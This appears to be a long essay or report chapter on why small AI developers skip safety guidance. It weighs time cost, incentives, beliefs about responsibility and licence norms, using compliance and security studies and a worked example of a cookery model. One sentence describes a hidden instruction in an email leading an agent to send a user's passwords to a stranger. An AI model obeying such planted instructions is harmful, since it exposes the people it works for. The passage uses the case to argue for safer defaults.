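Few of the AI studies compare the reasons people give with what they do. *Factors affecting food safety compliance within small and medium-sized enterprises* (Yapp and Fairman, 2006) makes that comparison for roughly 80 catering businesses in England and Wales. Yapp and Fairman read each business's inspection history, interviewed the owner and carried out their own inspection of the premises.

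| Barrier to compliance | Share of businesses |
| --- | --- |
| Lack of motivation | All but one |
| Lack of trust in the rules or the inspectors | 83% |
| Lack of knowledge | 62% |
| Lack of time | 54% |
| Unaware of problems until the inspector raised them | About a third |
| Lack of money | About 20% |

Yapp and Fairman conclude that owners' complaints about money and time reflected the low priority they gave to food safety more than a real barrier. Many of the rules required good hygiene habits and no costly equipment. Some owners said they could not find a builder to do repairs, but further questioning showed that they had not looked very hard. Some experienced caterers also saw little use in standard thermometers, including a pub owner who said, "I usually find the best test is the finger test."

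This is the strongest evidence here against taking complaints about time at face value. But the finding on motivation can't explain why some businesses complied more than others, because nearly all of them shared the same fault. Knowledge did make a difference, since owners who had attended a seminar or received an advisory visit understood the reasons for the rules better and had put more of the rules into practice.

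The same was true of hazard analysis, in which a business works out where its food could become unsafe and how to prevent it. This is the closest equivalent in a kitchen to assessing an AI model's risks. About 42% of owners did not understand what hazard analysis meant or how to do it. Those who did understand often lacked only the time to write it down, while lack of time was a reason the others did not do it at all. Every business with a written plan had received help from an inspector or a consultant, and only about half of these businesses had ever reviewed their plan.

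Over two thirds of the owners waited for someone else to tell them what was wrong. Hutter and Amodu (2008), in *Risk Regulation and Compliance*, report a related finding by Fairman and Yapp, that small firms equated compliance with "doing all they were told to at an inspection". By that standard, an owner who fixed everything listed at the last inspection was complying, even if new problems had appeared since. Davies describes the same misunderstanding among Australian food businesses with repeated violations, whose owners saw their record as proof of compliance because they had followed the council's directions each time.

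No inspector tells the cookery developer what her model card lacks, so she could easily take the lack of objections to mean that it is acceptable. Shorter guidance would save her some reading, but she still would not know that she had missed something.

### The 40-minute model card

The main objection to the view that following the guidance takes too much time is that most developers don't write a model card, even though a good one takes about 40 minutes. A hobbyist with five hours a week could finish one in an evening. If 40 minutes is still too much for her, the obstacle seems to be that she sees too little value in the card.

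That figure comes from an expert, but its more important limitation is that it covers only the writing. The most useful parts of a card contain test results, so a developer who hasn't tested her model has little to put in them.

Hopkins and Booth give no price for a basic safety test, but a rough calculation suggests that most of the cost is the developer's time. Suppose the cookery developer spends ten hours writing 300 questions, at two minutes each, on topics such as undercooked beans, home canning, allergies and food for babies. She puts them to both the original model and her fine-tune, to see whether her training made anything worse, and spends another ten hours reading the 600 answers at one minute each. At $40 an hour, her time is worth $800. If a rented graphics card costs $2 an hour and takes two hours to produce the answers, the computing costs $4. These figures are illustrative,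 but they would have to be far off before computing became the main expense.

Twenty hours is 30 times as long as writing the card takes, and the testing gives only fairly weak assurance. If the true rate of dangerous answers is p, the chance of seeing none in n questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p of about 3/n, so 300 safe answers are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 1%. If users ask the model 10,000 questions, as many as 100 answers could be dangerous, and that assumes her test questions resemble theirs. To lower the limit to 0.1%, she would need 3,000 questions, and reading the fine-tune's answers alone would take 50 hours. The number of questions depends on how rare the failure is, not on how many people the developer has, so testing is most burdensome for someone working alone. She also has to repeat much of it whenever she retrains the model.

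She could cut the time a great deal by using an existing set of questions and having a second language model grade the answers. If she checked 30 of the grades herself, the job might take an afternoon. But she would need to know that a suitable set existed, and know enough about food safety to notice when the grader was wrong. Most of what she would still need is expertise, which Deng and colleagues also found in short supply at companies that employ people for this work.

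Cost is therefore a good explanation for missing test results, but it doesn't explain well why some cards say nothing about safety at all. The developer could write "I have not tested whether this model gives safe advice about food" in under a minute, and a parent reading the card would benefit from knowing it.

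## The view that ignoring the guidance is a reasonable choice

A developer with the time and skills to write a model card might still not write one, because she would get very little from it. The best-known version of this argument comes from computer security. Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that people who reject security advice are often right to, because the effort is certain and falls on them, while the benefit is small, uncertain or goes to someone else.

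### Herley's arithmetic

Following security advice takes effort, often every day, whether or not an attack ever comes. Herley values users' time at $14.50 an hour, twice the US minimum wage, and counts 180 million American adults online. An hour from each of them is worth $2.6 billion in total.

The benefit of security advice can't exceed the harm done by the attack it addresses. If a share p of users fall victim each year and each loses H, the average harm per user is p × H. Advice that lowers the risk by Δp saves Δp × H, and it is worth following only if the burden of following it is smaller than that. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends ten hours repairing the damage. The average harm is six minutes a year, so advice that takes more than about a second a day wastes more time than the attack.

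Herley applies this to phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into typing their passwords. The usual advice was to read web addresses carefully. He puts direct US losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents per user, which someone on the minimum wage earns in less than three minutes. He also estimates that if phishing catches 0.37% of users a year and each victim spends ten hours sorting it out, the average user loses 2.2 minutes a year. Reading addresses for a minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as much.

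The minute a day is an assumption, but the conclusion hardly depends on it. Even one second a day would add up to six minutes a year, nearly three times the harm. Herley's limit of 0.36 seconds a day is too generous, because he applies it to advice that only halves the risk.

Users may not bear the losses from phishing. Several large American banks promised to refund stolen money, and federal rules capped liability at $50 for customers who reported the loss within two days. If a customer's bank refunds everything, avoiding phishing saves her only the trouble of dealing with the aftermath.

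His estimate for passwords is weaker. A typical user had 25 accounts and 6.5 passwords, so following the rule against reuse meant remembering almost four times as many passwords. He compares that effort with PayPal's total fraud, which he takes to be $8.8 million a year, or about 13 cents for each of 70 million users. But he treats PayPal's fraud rate as a share of its revenue, while payment companies usually state fraud as a share of the money they process. If PayPal did too, and its fees were about 3% of payments, the loss per user would be nearly thirty times higher and would justify about half an hour of effort a year.

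Herley's most extreme case is certificate warnings, which browsers show when they cannot confirm a website's identity. He could find no evidence that one had ever saved a user from harm, since phishing sites almost never used certificates. He says attackers avoided certificates because a warning might put victims off. That weakens the rest of his argument a little, because the losses he counts are those that remain while browsers show warnings and some people take care. Further effort could save no more than those losses, but losses might rise if everyone stopped taking care.

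Herley doesn't think the advice is useless, and he says his paper is not "an encouragement to end-users to ignore security policies or advice". He wants experts to find out how often each attack succeeds, drop outdated advice, rank what is left, and aim it at the people most at risk. The US government's list for home users had 51 tips at the time, each with at least a page of explanation.

### When the benefit goes to other people

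In Herley's examples, most of the effort protects the person who makes it, while a model card mainly protects strangers. A developer therefore has less personal reason to write a model card than a bank customer has to read web addresses. But the social case for writing one can be much stronger, because the developer does the work once and thousands of people may benefit.

Two conditions separate these cases. Let c be the cost of the task, b the gain to the person who does it, q the chance of a penalty for skipping it, L the size of that penalty, and E the benefit to everyone else.

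- She follows the guidance if b + qL > c.
- Society gains if b + E > c.

The penalty appears only in the first condition because a fine moves money from one person to another without preventing any harm itself.

The figures in this example are invented. A card takes the solo developer with the cookery model 50 minutes, which at $40 an hour costs $33. She expects a private gain of $5, perhaps from a few extra users, and faces no penalty. Each downloader gains 10 cents on average, as they would if the card spared one in 10,000 of them a $1,000 harm.

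| Downloaders | Developer's gain | Downloaders' gain | Total gain less the $33 cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | $5 | $5 | −$23 |
| 280 | $5 | $28 | $0 |
| 1,000 | $5 | $100 | $72 |

She skips the card in every row, because $5 is less than $33. With 1,000 downloaders, her reasonable choice costs society $72. With 50, society is better off if she skips it. Herley's harsher conclusion then applies, because the advice would do more harm than good. Since most models on Hugging Face have hardly any users, a rule that every model needs a full card could easily waste more effort than it saves.

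The result depends heavily on the 10-cent figure. If it applies only to people who read the card, and one downloader in ten does, the benefit from 1,000 downloads falls to $10 and the card is no longer worth writing. But suppose a warning about home canning prevented one death per million downloads, and a death counts as a loss of $10 million. The benefit would then be $10 per download, and three downloads would justify the card. Averages like Herley's work well when the harm is ten hours of clearing up, but they are much less certain when it is very rare and very large.

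### What startups gain from acting responsibly

The $5 figure is also a guess. The one experiment on whether a better card brings more downloads had mixed results, and among the most popular models, downloads barely predict how much safety information a card contains. There is more evidence about companies, whose investors and business partners might reward them.

Bessen, Impink and Seamans surveyed AI startups in early 2021 for *Ethical AI Development* (2022) and received 225 responses, a response rate of 6%. Of the startups that responded, 58% had a set of ethical AI principles. Because of those principles, 23% of startups had turned down business, 21% had dropped training data and 7% had dismissed an employee. More than half of the startups with principles had taken at least one of these steps.

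Startups that shared data with a large technology company were 23 percentage points more likely to have principles, 23 points more likely to have turned down business because of them, and 15 points more likely to have dropped data. Data access is valuable to a young AI company, so a partner that cares about ethics could make principles profitable. But partners may also choose startups that already have principles, or teach startups about ethics, and Bessen and colleagues do not claim to know whether the principles or the partnership came first. Their results on investors are inconsistent. The abstract links earlier funding from institutional investors to having principles, but in the main regression, startups with such funding were 25 points less likely to have them.

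*The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* (Impink, 2024) reports on funding at 376 startups, using a later round of the survey. Ethics policies were not linked to more funding, but costly actions were, including dropping data, turning down business and hiring programmers from minorities. Gilbert + Tobin's *Start-ups and AI ethics*, a law firm's summary of the research, adds that the link was weak for startups that had taken one such action and significant for those that had taken three or more. The researchers reason that any startup can copy a policy from another company's website, so investors learn very little from one.

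This fits the idea that companies do what pays, but the money could also come first, since a startup with plenty of cash can afford to refuse a customer. Hiring is an even more doubtful measure, because a fast-growing startup hires more programmers and is therefore more likely to have hired at least one from a minority.

Companies can also gain by attracting staff. *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices* (Ahmed and Jia, 2024) collects the responsible AI principles of over 8,700 firms and argues that competition for AI scientists, who tend to favour such principles, pushes firms to adopt them. A solo developer has no investors or data partners to impress and nobody to recruit. Her gain is probably closer to the invented $5 than to anything a startup receives, unless she wants a job at one of these companies and her card helps her get it.

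### The cost of labelling AI-made work

Labelling a video takes a few seconds, so the time hardly matters. The creator's main cost may be a smaller or less friendly audience.

Carney et al. analysed TikTok posts made after the platform introduced its AI disclosure policy and ran eight experiments. Disclosure reduced engagement because viewers felt less connected to the creator, partly because they thought the creator had made less effort. Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement* puts the drop at 7 to 8% fewer likes, based on more than 1.1 million posts. The loss disappeared when the AI tool seemed to take effort to use.

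Other researchers found larger losses when they asked people directly. In *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, Sørensen describes two online experiments with almost 700 participants. Labeling an emotional post as AI-generated lowered emotional engagement by about 46 percentage points. For an informative post, the drop was about 27 points. Labels saying that AI had only enhanced the post had roughly half the effect. Participants were reacting to posts in a survey, so these figures don't translate into lost likes.

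The penalty extends beyond social media. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* covers 16 experiments with 27,000 participants, in which readers rated the same writing 6.2% lower on average when they learned that AI was involved. PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds AI stigma on Steam* reports an analyst's finding that games on the Steam store that disclosed AI use had about 53% fewer reviews than similar games that did not. The raw difference was slight, and the larger figure appeared only after the analyst adjusted for publisher, experience and type of game. Developers who use AI may also spend less on the rest of the game or on advertising it, which could explain part of the gap.

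Not every study finds a penalty for labelling. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) reports no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI content on TikTok. In its first TikTok sample, 58% of the AI content had no label, and in its second, 41%, which gives a rough idea of how often people label. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, a systematic review of research on journalism, reports that most effects on credibility were absent or depended on the circumstances. *From AI labels to trust* describes an experiment in which a label made videos seem less authentic but had no direct effect on trust or willingness to share them. The penalty seems most likely where the audience values a personal connection with the creator, which many individual creators rely on to make their living.

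A creator who hides her use of AI takes a different risk. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) summarises 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Clients trusted graphic designers 20% less after the designers disclosed AI use, and softer wording, such as saying that a human had reviewed the work, did not prevent a loss of trust. But trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use. Suppose a designer would lose 40% of her clients' trust if exposed, a figure invented for the example. She would then lose less trust on average by hiding her AI use, as long as the chance of exposure is below 50%. If detection is unreliable and nobody checks, a designer who cares only about her clients' trust will stay silent.

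Her silence also affects other people. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* reports a survey experiment with 877 people in Germany, in which labels made AI-generated images seem less authentic, as intended. Seeing some labelled posts also made other content seem slightly more authentic. Honest creators who label their work may therefore make a dishonest creator's unlabelled fake a little more believable.

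A drop in likes or belief doesn't always harm society. If viewers liked a video because they thought a person had filmed it, the label has corrected their mistake. The creator then loses likes because viewers are better informed, and softening the label to protect her income would remove some of its benefit. Sørensen quotes Michael Wessel, one of the researchers, as saying that many platforms make labels easy to overlook. That probably reduces the penalty for creators, but viewers who miss a label can't benefit from it.

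### Making the guidance worth following

If people ignore guidance because it doesn't pay, someone has to change what they get for following it. In the cookery example, the developer would lose $28 by following the guidance, which costs $33 and brings a gain of $5. A $30 reward would be enough to change the developer's decision. With 1,000 downloaders, society would still gain $72, since the reward only moves money from one person to another.

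Buyers and investors could close the gap by asking for evidence. A company choosing an open-weight model could reject any without test results, and a public body could make test results a condition of its contracts. RFK Human Rights cites Radical Ventures, an investment firm that uses its term sheets to ask startups to adopt a policy for the ethical use of AI, but reports no measured result. A clause requiring a specific action would probably achieve more, since Impink found no link between a policy alone and funding, and startups can copy a policy in minutes. The nearest thing to a measured effect of outside demand is the 23-point difference for startups with data partners, which may not be causal. Demands from buyers and investors don't affect hobbyists whose users neither pay nor ask for evidence.

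Model hubs could reward her with a visible badge or a higher place in search results, which might easily be worth $28 to someone who publishes to build a reputation. But if a program awards the badge to any card with text under "Limitations", a one-line disclaimer will qualify, and the hub will get more cards that comply only on paper. A badge for publishing the results of a particular test would be harder to earn without running the test.

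Paying maintainers is the most direct method. Tidelift's survey suggests that this works, though the survey can't show that the pay caused the extra work. Funders can also direct money to where it benefits more people, by choosing projects with many users over a model with 50 downloads.

Public funding makes sense when a benefit is spread so widely that no single user would pay for it. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that safety work on open models, such as attacking a model to find its faults and watching for new harms, needs steady investment that volunteers can't reliably provide. They want governments to pay for infrastructure, data and the later stages of training. The paper doesn't test this policy, but a small example shows why it could work. Writing the cookery developer's 300 test questions would cost $400 of her time. If a public body paid for one good set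 and 100 developers used it, the cost would be $4 per developer.

This last remedy would also help if the obstacle were lack of time. Giving a developer free time with no conditions would help distinguish the two explanations. She would spend some of it testing her model if time were all she lacked, but if testing isn't worth doing for her, she would probably add a feature instead, and only a reward tied to the test would change her mind.

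### Where the argument falls short

Some people follow guidance at a loss. Many developers publish model cards though no inspector makes them do so, and some of the startups in Bessen and colleagues' survey gave up sales for their principles. A defender of Herley's view can reply that a clear conscience is a private gain and should count toward b. Winter and May's findings on moral motives support including it. But if b can include any motive, the condition fits whatever people do and predicts nothing unless someone measures the motives separately.

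Herley also claims that users understand their risks better than the experts do. This is doubtful even in security, because he complains that nobody has data on how often most attacks succeed. Still, a bank customer who reuses a password for ten years without trouble has learned something about her own risk. But the cookery developer will probably never hear about it if a stranger falls ill after following her model's advice on canning beans, so she has very little evidence for her belief that the card would have helped nobody.

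Some advice is still worth following. Herley expects people to adopt advice that offers enough benefit for the effort, and the effort can be reduced. A password manager, for example, makes it far easier to have a separate password for every site than it was to remember 25 of them. Stating on the card that nobody has tested the model's food advice takes under a minute, which is less than 70 cents of the developer's time. Even the invented $5 gain is several times that amount.

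A developer might leave out an admission about her model's weaknesses because it could put users off, as happens to creators who label their work. In that case she is weighing the benefits against the drawbacks, and a model hub could change her decision by asking every developer the same question, so that a frank answer no longer made her model look worse than the rest. But she may never have considered including the admission. If she thinks safety guidance is for large laboratories, she has not weighed the benefits and drawbacks of following it, and a greater reward for doing so would not influence her until she realised that the guidance was meant for her.

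## The view that developers do not think the guidance applies to them

A developer may have the time, skill and incentive to test her model but still not follow the safety guidance because she thinks that is someone else's job. The developer of the recipe model may believe it is too small or harmless to need a risk assessment. The volunteer who maintains the AI agent may believe that whoever installs it is responsible for what it does. Other developers believe that an open-source project should not tell people what they may use it for.

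If beliefs like these are the obstacle, the remedy is to state plainly whom the guidance covers and to have people whom developers respect endorse it. This may work better on some beliefs than on others. A good example might persuade a developer who doubts that a cookery model can hurt anyone, since that is a question of fact. But who is to blame for misuse is a moral question, and clearer wording is unlikely to change the minds of people who oppose restrictions on use as a deliberate matter of principle.

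### Projects that seem harmless

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes about 22 hours of meetings that the researchers observed at a technology organisation in 2023. The organisation wanted its data scientists to do "responsible AI" (RAI) work, such as checking whether a system might treat some people unfairly. A governance team had written templates and training materials and coached people through them. When the researchers asked one data scientist about possible problems, the data scientist immediately answered, "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". Another skipped the template's sections on fairness and validation. One team filled in its templates afterwards, only to show clients that it had complied.

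This counts against the view that people mainly lack help, since these data scientists had plenty. But they also had client deadlines, and may have called the risks low partly because they were busy. Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage also contributes. The best-known stories about AI bias concern race and gender, so people whose projects involve neither may conclude that they have nothing to check. This conjecture comes from one organisation, but it would fit the cookery developer, who has probably never seen a news story about a recipe model.

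### What publishers write about the AI Act

The EU's AI Act offers another way to look for such beliefs, because some publishers state on a card whether they think the law covers them. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) collected the cards of public models, datasets and demo applications on Hugging Face up to 2 September 2026, a month after the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. They searched more than 4.2 million cards for the Act's name, abbreviation and number, and two people classified the 2,000 that matched. Only 1,394 cards, or 0.033% of all those searched, referred to the Act.

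Of these, 1,012 were model cards, about one in every 2,000 on the site. Owners had written a short statement of compliance or responsibility on 955 of them (94%). Some declared that their model complied, some told users in the EU that compliance was up to them, and some assigned their model to one of the Act's risk categories. The statements were mostly about who was responsible and included little about how anyone had complied.

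Only nine cards contained an argument that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. One owner wrote that the model was not a general-purpose model because its training had taken fewer than 10²³ operations. That threshold comes from Commission guidelines, not the Act. The guidelines are not legally binding and give the figure only as an indication. The owner may be right that the model is not general-purpose, but a model outside that category can still be subject to duties that depend on how people use it.

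The cookery model is far below that figure. A common estimate of training effort is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. If the developer fine-tunes a 3-billion-parameter model on 7.5 million tokens, the training takes 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (7.5 × 10⁶), or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, which is roughly a millionth of 10²³. She could reasonably infer that rules for general-purpose models were not written for her, but the calculation doesn't show whether her model gives safe advice about kidney beans.

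The 0.033% figure does not prove that publishers ignore the law. A publisher can comply without naming the Act, for instance by posting a summary of the training data, and many models may be exempt from some or all of its duties. The search also left out cards in other languages and models that people must request access to. A card that doesn't mention the Act could come from a publisher who has never heard of it, has no time for it or thinks it covers only large companies, and somebody would have to ask publishers to find out which.

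### "You can't blame the paint manufacturer"

For *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed eleven people involved in an open-source program for making deepfakes, which are videos that put one person's face on another's body. According to a 2019 study they cite, 96% of deepfakes online were non-consensual pornography. The researchers chose this project because its leaders had publicly opposed such uses, so its members had probably thought more about misuse than most developers.

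Several participants placed the responsibility with users. They compared the program to paint or Photoshop, saying that nobody blames the makers of those for an offensive picture. Many also thought that deepfake technology would spread whatever they did, because the original face-swapping code was already circulating widely. The leaders had discussed adding a watermark or a filter for pornographic content, but many participants saw "no point", since anyone can remove such restrictions from open code. One leader expected users to move to a modified copy of the program whose community had no ethical rules.

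One participant partly disagreed. He thought people who want to make such pornography mostly don't care how the software works, so a restriction would stop many of them, though not skilled programmers. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse the program and 5% of them could remove the filter. The filter would then stop 950 people, unless one of the other 50 published an unfiltered version that was just as easy to install. A safeguard is therefore less effective when people can easily find a copy without it.

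Widder and colleagues distinguish harm caused by faults in software from harm caused by how people use it. Open code helps with faults because anyone can inspect it, but it helps much less with misuse because nobody can see what people do with their own copies. "Users are responsible" is therefore a weak defence for the agent maintainer. If a hidden instruction in an email makes his agent send someone's passwords to a stranger, the user never chose that use, and a safer default might have prevented it.

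Coraline Ada Ehmke, a developer who campaigns for more ethical responsibility in open source, asks whether such arguments are "comforting fictions" that keep programmers from facing the effects of their work. Some of them may be. But the participants were right that withdrawing their own project would not have ended deepfakes, though a person can sincerely believe this and still use it as an excuse.

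### The right to use software for any purpose

The deepfake project's leaders also felt unable to restrict how people used their code, because they had released it under the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone use it for any purpose. Widder and colleagues point out that the leaders chose this licence themselves, although changing it now would require the consent of many anonymous contributors.

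The principle is much older than today's AI. Supporters of free software call the right to run a program for any purpose "freedom 0". The Open Source Definition, which the Open Source Initiative (OSI) maintains, has a matching rule that a licence must not restrict anyone from using a program in a specific field of endeavour, such as business or genetic research. The OSI has since written a definition for AI systems. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) explains that this definition requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose.

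Behavioural-use licences break this rule deliberately. They let people download and change a model but forbid certain uses, such as harassment or creating malware. Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma models are well-known examples of models with such licences. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, found these licences on 12.1% of licensed models on Hugging Face, and conventional open-source licences on 61.5%. The researchers also run a website that generates behavioural-use licences, with ten compulsory prohibitions and fifteen optional ones. People used it to write more than 300 licences in 14 months.

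People who defend the open-source rule do not claim that every use is acceptable. Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022) describes the Free Software Foundation's argument that a licence must not forbid even torture, because the ban would be unenforceable. The foundation also argues that if such bans were enforceable, one author might forbid meat production and another war. Obeying every author's list would become practically impossible, which would push people towards proprietary software. The OSI accepts that "giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too."

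The concern about conflicting lists is reasonable. Fifteen optional clauses can combine in 2¹⁵ = 32,768 ways, so two developers who use the same generator could easily produce different licences, and an application built on 20 such components might have to obey 20 lists. The similar wording of many of these licences reduces the problem, since they forbid similar things. The objection about enforcement is harder to answer. McDuff and colleagues acknowledge that scanning tools can find code under such a licence but are less able to show how people use it. Small publishers may struggle to find out what anyone does with their models.

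A developer who releases a model under an open-source licence cannot withdraw that permission if she later finds she misjudged the risk. *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of WizardLM 2, which Microsoft released under the Apache licence and soon deleted because it had not tested the model for toxic output. People had already downloaded and reshared it, and Microsoft could not revoke their permission. Gagnon and colleagues propose licences that would let a publisher require an update, add a restriction or revoke the licence, provided that she acts in good faith and treats all users alike. They doubt that everyone with a downstream copy would comply.

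The dispute over use restrictions hardly matters for most guidance. Even among the most popular models, only about a fifth have an acceptable use policy. A developer can test her model, describe its faults and choose careful defaults without restricting how anyone uses it. Objecting to use restrictions on principle gives her a reason to skip those restrictions, but not the tests.

### How licence terms get lost

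Even when publishers restrict use, developers who build on the model often drop the terms. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the licences of 9,112 popular models with those of GitHub projects whose code loaded them. They classed 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and a project as licence conflicts. In 85% of these conflicts, the model had an AI-specific licence and the project had a permissive one such as MIT. Only 0.4% of projects that used a model with an AI-specific licence kept a licence of that kind.

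The 35.5% figure depends heavily on how one interprets the licences. Under a European Commission compatibility table, which does not account for AI-specific terms, the share is 3.2%. A project may also contain only a line of code that downloads the model from Hugging Face. The user then still receives the model under its original terms, so putting an MIT licence on the project's own code may not remove any of them. The researchers count this as a conflict because AI licences commonly require applications to include the original terms.

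Laufer and colleagues found a shift towards permissive licences, and among models it starts mostly from licences that limit use. When they ordered licences by the direction in which people changed them, seven of the first eight were Gemma, Llama or OpenRAIL licences.

These developers do not necessarily all object to limits on use. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, examined permissive licences, which mainly require people to pass on the licence text and a copyright notice. Even when a model came with both, only 5.75% of the applications that used it kept the notice. Few people oppose copyright notices on principle, so carelessness or ignorance is a likelier cause. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) provides similar evidence. In 91,067 of the 232,270 chains it covers from dataset through model to application, an unknown licence became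 a definite one further down, evidently because somebody chose a label without a clear one to copy.

Custom seems to matter too. On GitHub, where developers customarily put a licence file in a project's main folder, 74.2% of the permissively licensed applications had both the licence text and a copyright notice. Only 3.2% of the permissively licensed models had both on Hugging Face, where publishers can just name the licence in the model card's metadata. The difference is too large to attribute to developers' principles, especially since many developers use both sites.

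### What might change their minds

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues call for clearer guidance on whom the AI Act covers, but they did not test whether it would change what publishers do. Clearer guidance would correct mistakes like the one about 10²³ operations. It would also tell many small publishers that they are exempt, and some might then do less than before. People may also resist a rule that they know applies to them. For *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at AI startups. The entrepreneurs welcomed privacy regulation because it matched their own values, but had more mixed opinions of the US Food and Drug Administration's process for approving AI medical devices.

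The evidence on persuasion is better. After their observations, Nahar and colleagues built a tool that uses a language model to write stories about harm that a person's own project could cause. They designed the stories to be concrete, severe, surprising, varied and relevant. In one, a maintenance system postpones repairs to a building's accessibility lift because hardly anyone uses it, and the lift breaks down and traps a disabled employee for hours. A story for the cookery developer might have a nursery cook follow the model's slow-cooker recipe for dried kidney beans. The beans never get hot enough to destroy their natural toxin, and twelve children fall ill.

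The researchers tested the stories with 29 practitioners, most of whom had not been advocates of responsible AI. Each participant looked for possible harms in one of their own projects, first without stories and then with either the designed stories or plainer ones that a language model wrote from a single prompt.

| Average per participant | Plain stories | Designed stories |
| --- | --- | --- |
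| Minutes on first task (no stories) | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on second task (with stories) | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in first task | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed in second task | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

One participant, who worked on code generation, first said that societal harms in that field were very low, then spent two minutes on the first task and listed none. After reading the designed stories, the same participant accepted that a coding tool could work less well for code that was not in English, and said, "I didn't know that certain things fall under RAI." This is very direct evidence for the belief explanation, because the participant had misunderstood what the subject included and was not short of time or weighing up rewards.

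The results do not yet show that stories make AI safer. The extra minutes include reading time, and one participant asked for three more stories and spent 31 minutes on the task. A facilitator guided every session, which probably made people more diligent than they would be alone. The researchers counted categories of harm but did not measure how likely each harm was, and a severe, surprising story could draw attention to a rare accident instead of a more ordinary fault that would hurt more people.

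Two months later, the researchers wrote to 25 participants, and nine replied. All six who had read the designed stories reported changes to their projects, such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection or adding safety checks before training. None of the three who had read the plain stories had changed theirs. Participants who had made changes were probably more likely to reply, though, and nobody checked their accounts.

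Peers can also set expectations, as the deepfake project's leaders tried to do. Since they could not prevent misuse, they refused to help with it and banned people who asked for advice on making pornographic deepfakes. This did not conflict with freedom 0, because volunteers may decide whom they help. Other members supported the rule, partly because they did not want their own work associated with pornography. But the leaders had no such influence outside their own forums. Crash reports sometimes showed that a user was making pornography, and one leader tried not to read those details because he needed the reports to improve the software. Widder and colleagues did not measure whether the refusals reduced the number of harmful videos.

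Developers may give less weight to criticism from strangers. Of the 41 Hugging Face discussions that referred to the AI Act, 15 reported an alleged violation, and one user had started ten of those. Repository owners hid two of the ten, and other people reported the user as spam in three. The cookery developer might listen more to someone whose models she admires, but none of these studies tested advice from a respected peer.

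Companies had also put pressure on the deepfake project's leaders. After media reports linked the project to non-consensual pornography, Google removed it from search results and GitHub put its page behind a login wall. One leader described the project's public statements on ethics as a response to this, while another remembered the members agreeing with one another. GitHub also required a code of conduct before it would remove the wall, and the project adopted one.

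## The view that platforms and upstream developers should do the work

Thousands of people, many of them working alone, are asked to do much the same safety work. A model hub, the maker of a popular tool or the company behind a base model could often do that work once for everyone. On this view, guidance goes unused because it is aimed at the wrong people, and the remedy is to change the tools and defaults small developers already rely on.

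A protection can cover more people when it is on by default than when the documentation recommends it. Suppose 100,000 people install an agent. If 10% follow the documentation's advice to turn on a protection, it covers 10,000 people. If the protection is already on and 20% turn it off, it covers 80,000, including people who never opened the documentation. These figures are invented, but computer security researchers have tested this idea on programmers.

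### How documentation and libraries affect security

Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) gave 54 Android developers, most of them students, four short programming tasks, such as storing a user's password on a phone. Every task had both secure and insecure solutions that worked. The researchers didn't mention security when they introduced the study. Some participants could use only Google's official documentation, some only the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, and some only two books, while the rest could use anything they liked.

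| Source of help | Tasks with working code | Working solutions that were secure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Official documentation | 40% | 18 of 21 (85.7%) |
| Books | 66% | 27 of 37 (73.0%) |
| Stack Overflow | 67% | 18 of 35 (51.4%) |

The official documentation and Stack Overflow groups each produced 18 solutions that worked and were secure, but the Stack Overflow group also produced 17 that worked but were insecure, compared with three from the documentation group. In real life, a developer who can't get the official method to work will try something else. Participants who were free to choose their sources often read the official pages first, then pasted code from Stack Overflow as time ran out, and 65.5% of their working solutions were secure. The professionals' code was no more secure than the students'.

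The people who run these sources therefore affect the security of many apps. According to *You Get Where You're Looking for*, an earlier report on the same experiment, only 17% of the 139 Stack Overflow threads that participants opened contained secure code. Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags (2021) found that insecure cryptography examples from Stack Overflow reach Google's top results and get more clicks than secure ones.

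To test the tools themselves, a second experiment by Acar, Backes and colleagues, *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*, randomly assigned Python programmers to one of five encryption libraries (packages of ready-made code that other programs can use). Some libraries leave choices such as the encryption method to the programmer, while simpler ones come with most of those choices already made. The results cover the 256 people who finished the tasks.

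Compared with PyCrypto, the most popular of the five libraries, the odds that a working solution was secure were about 25 times higher with Keyczar, 19 times higher with cryptography.io and 11 times higher with PyNaCl. The designers of all three meant them to be easy to use. The choice of library mattered more than years of Python experience, which made no significant difference to security.

But Keyczar had poor documentation, and the odds of getting working code with it were a tenth of those with PyCrypto. 23 Keyczar solutions worked, and 18 of those were secure. More people also gave up on Keyczar, so those who finished may have been unusually capable or persistent. The advantage of cryptography.io mostly disappeared in the harder tasks, probably because its simple functions didn't cover them and programmers had to use its low-level ones. In about 20% of working solutions across all five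 libraries, the programmer believed the code was secure when it wasn't.

### Warnings that appear with the mistake

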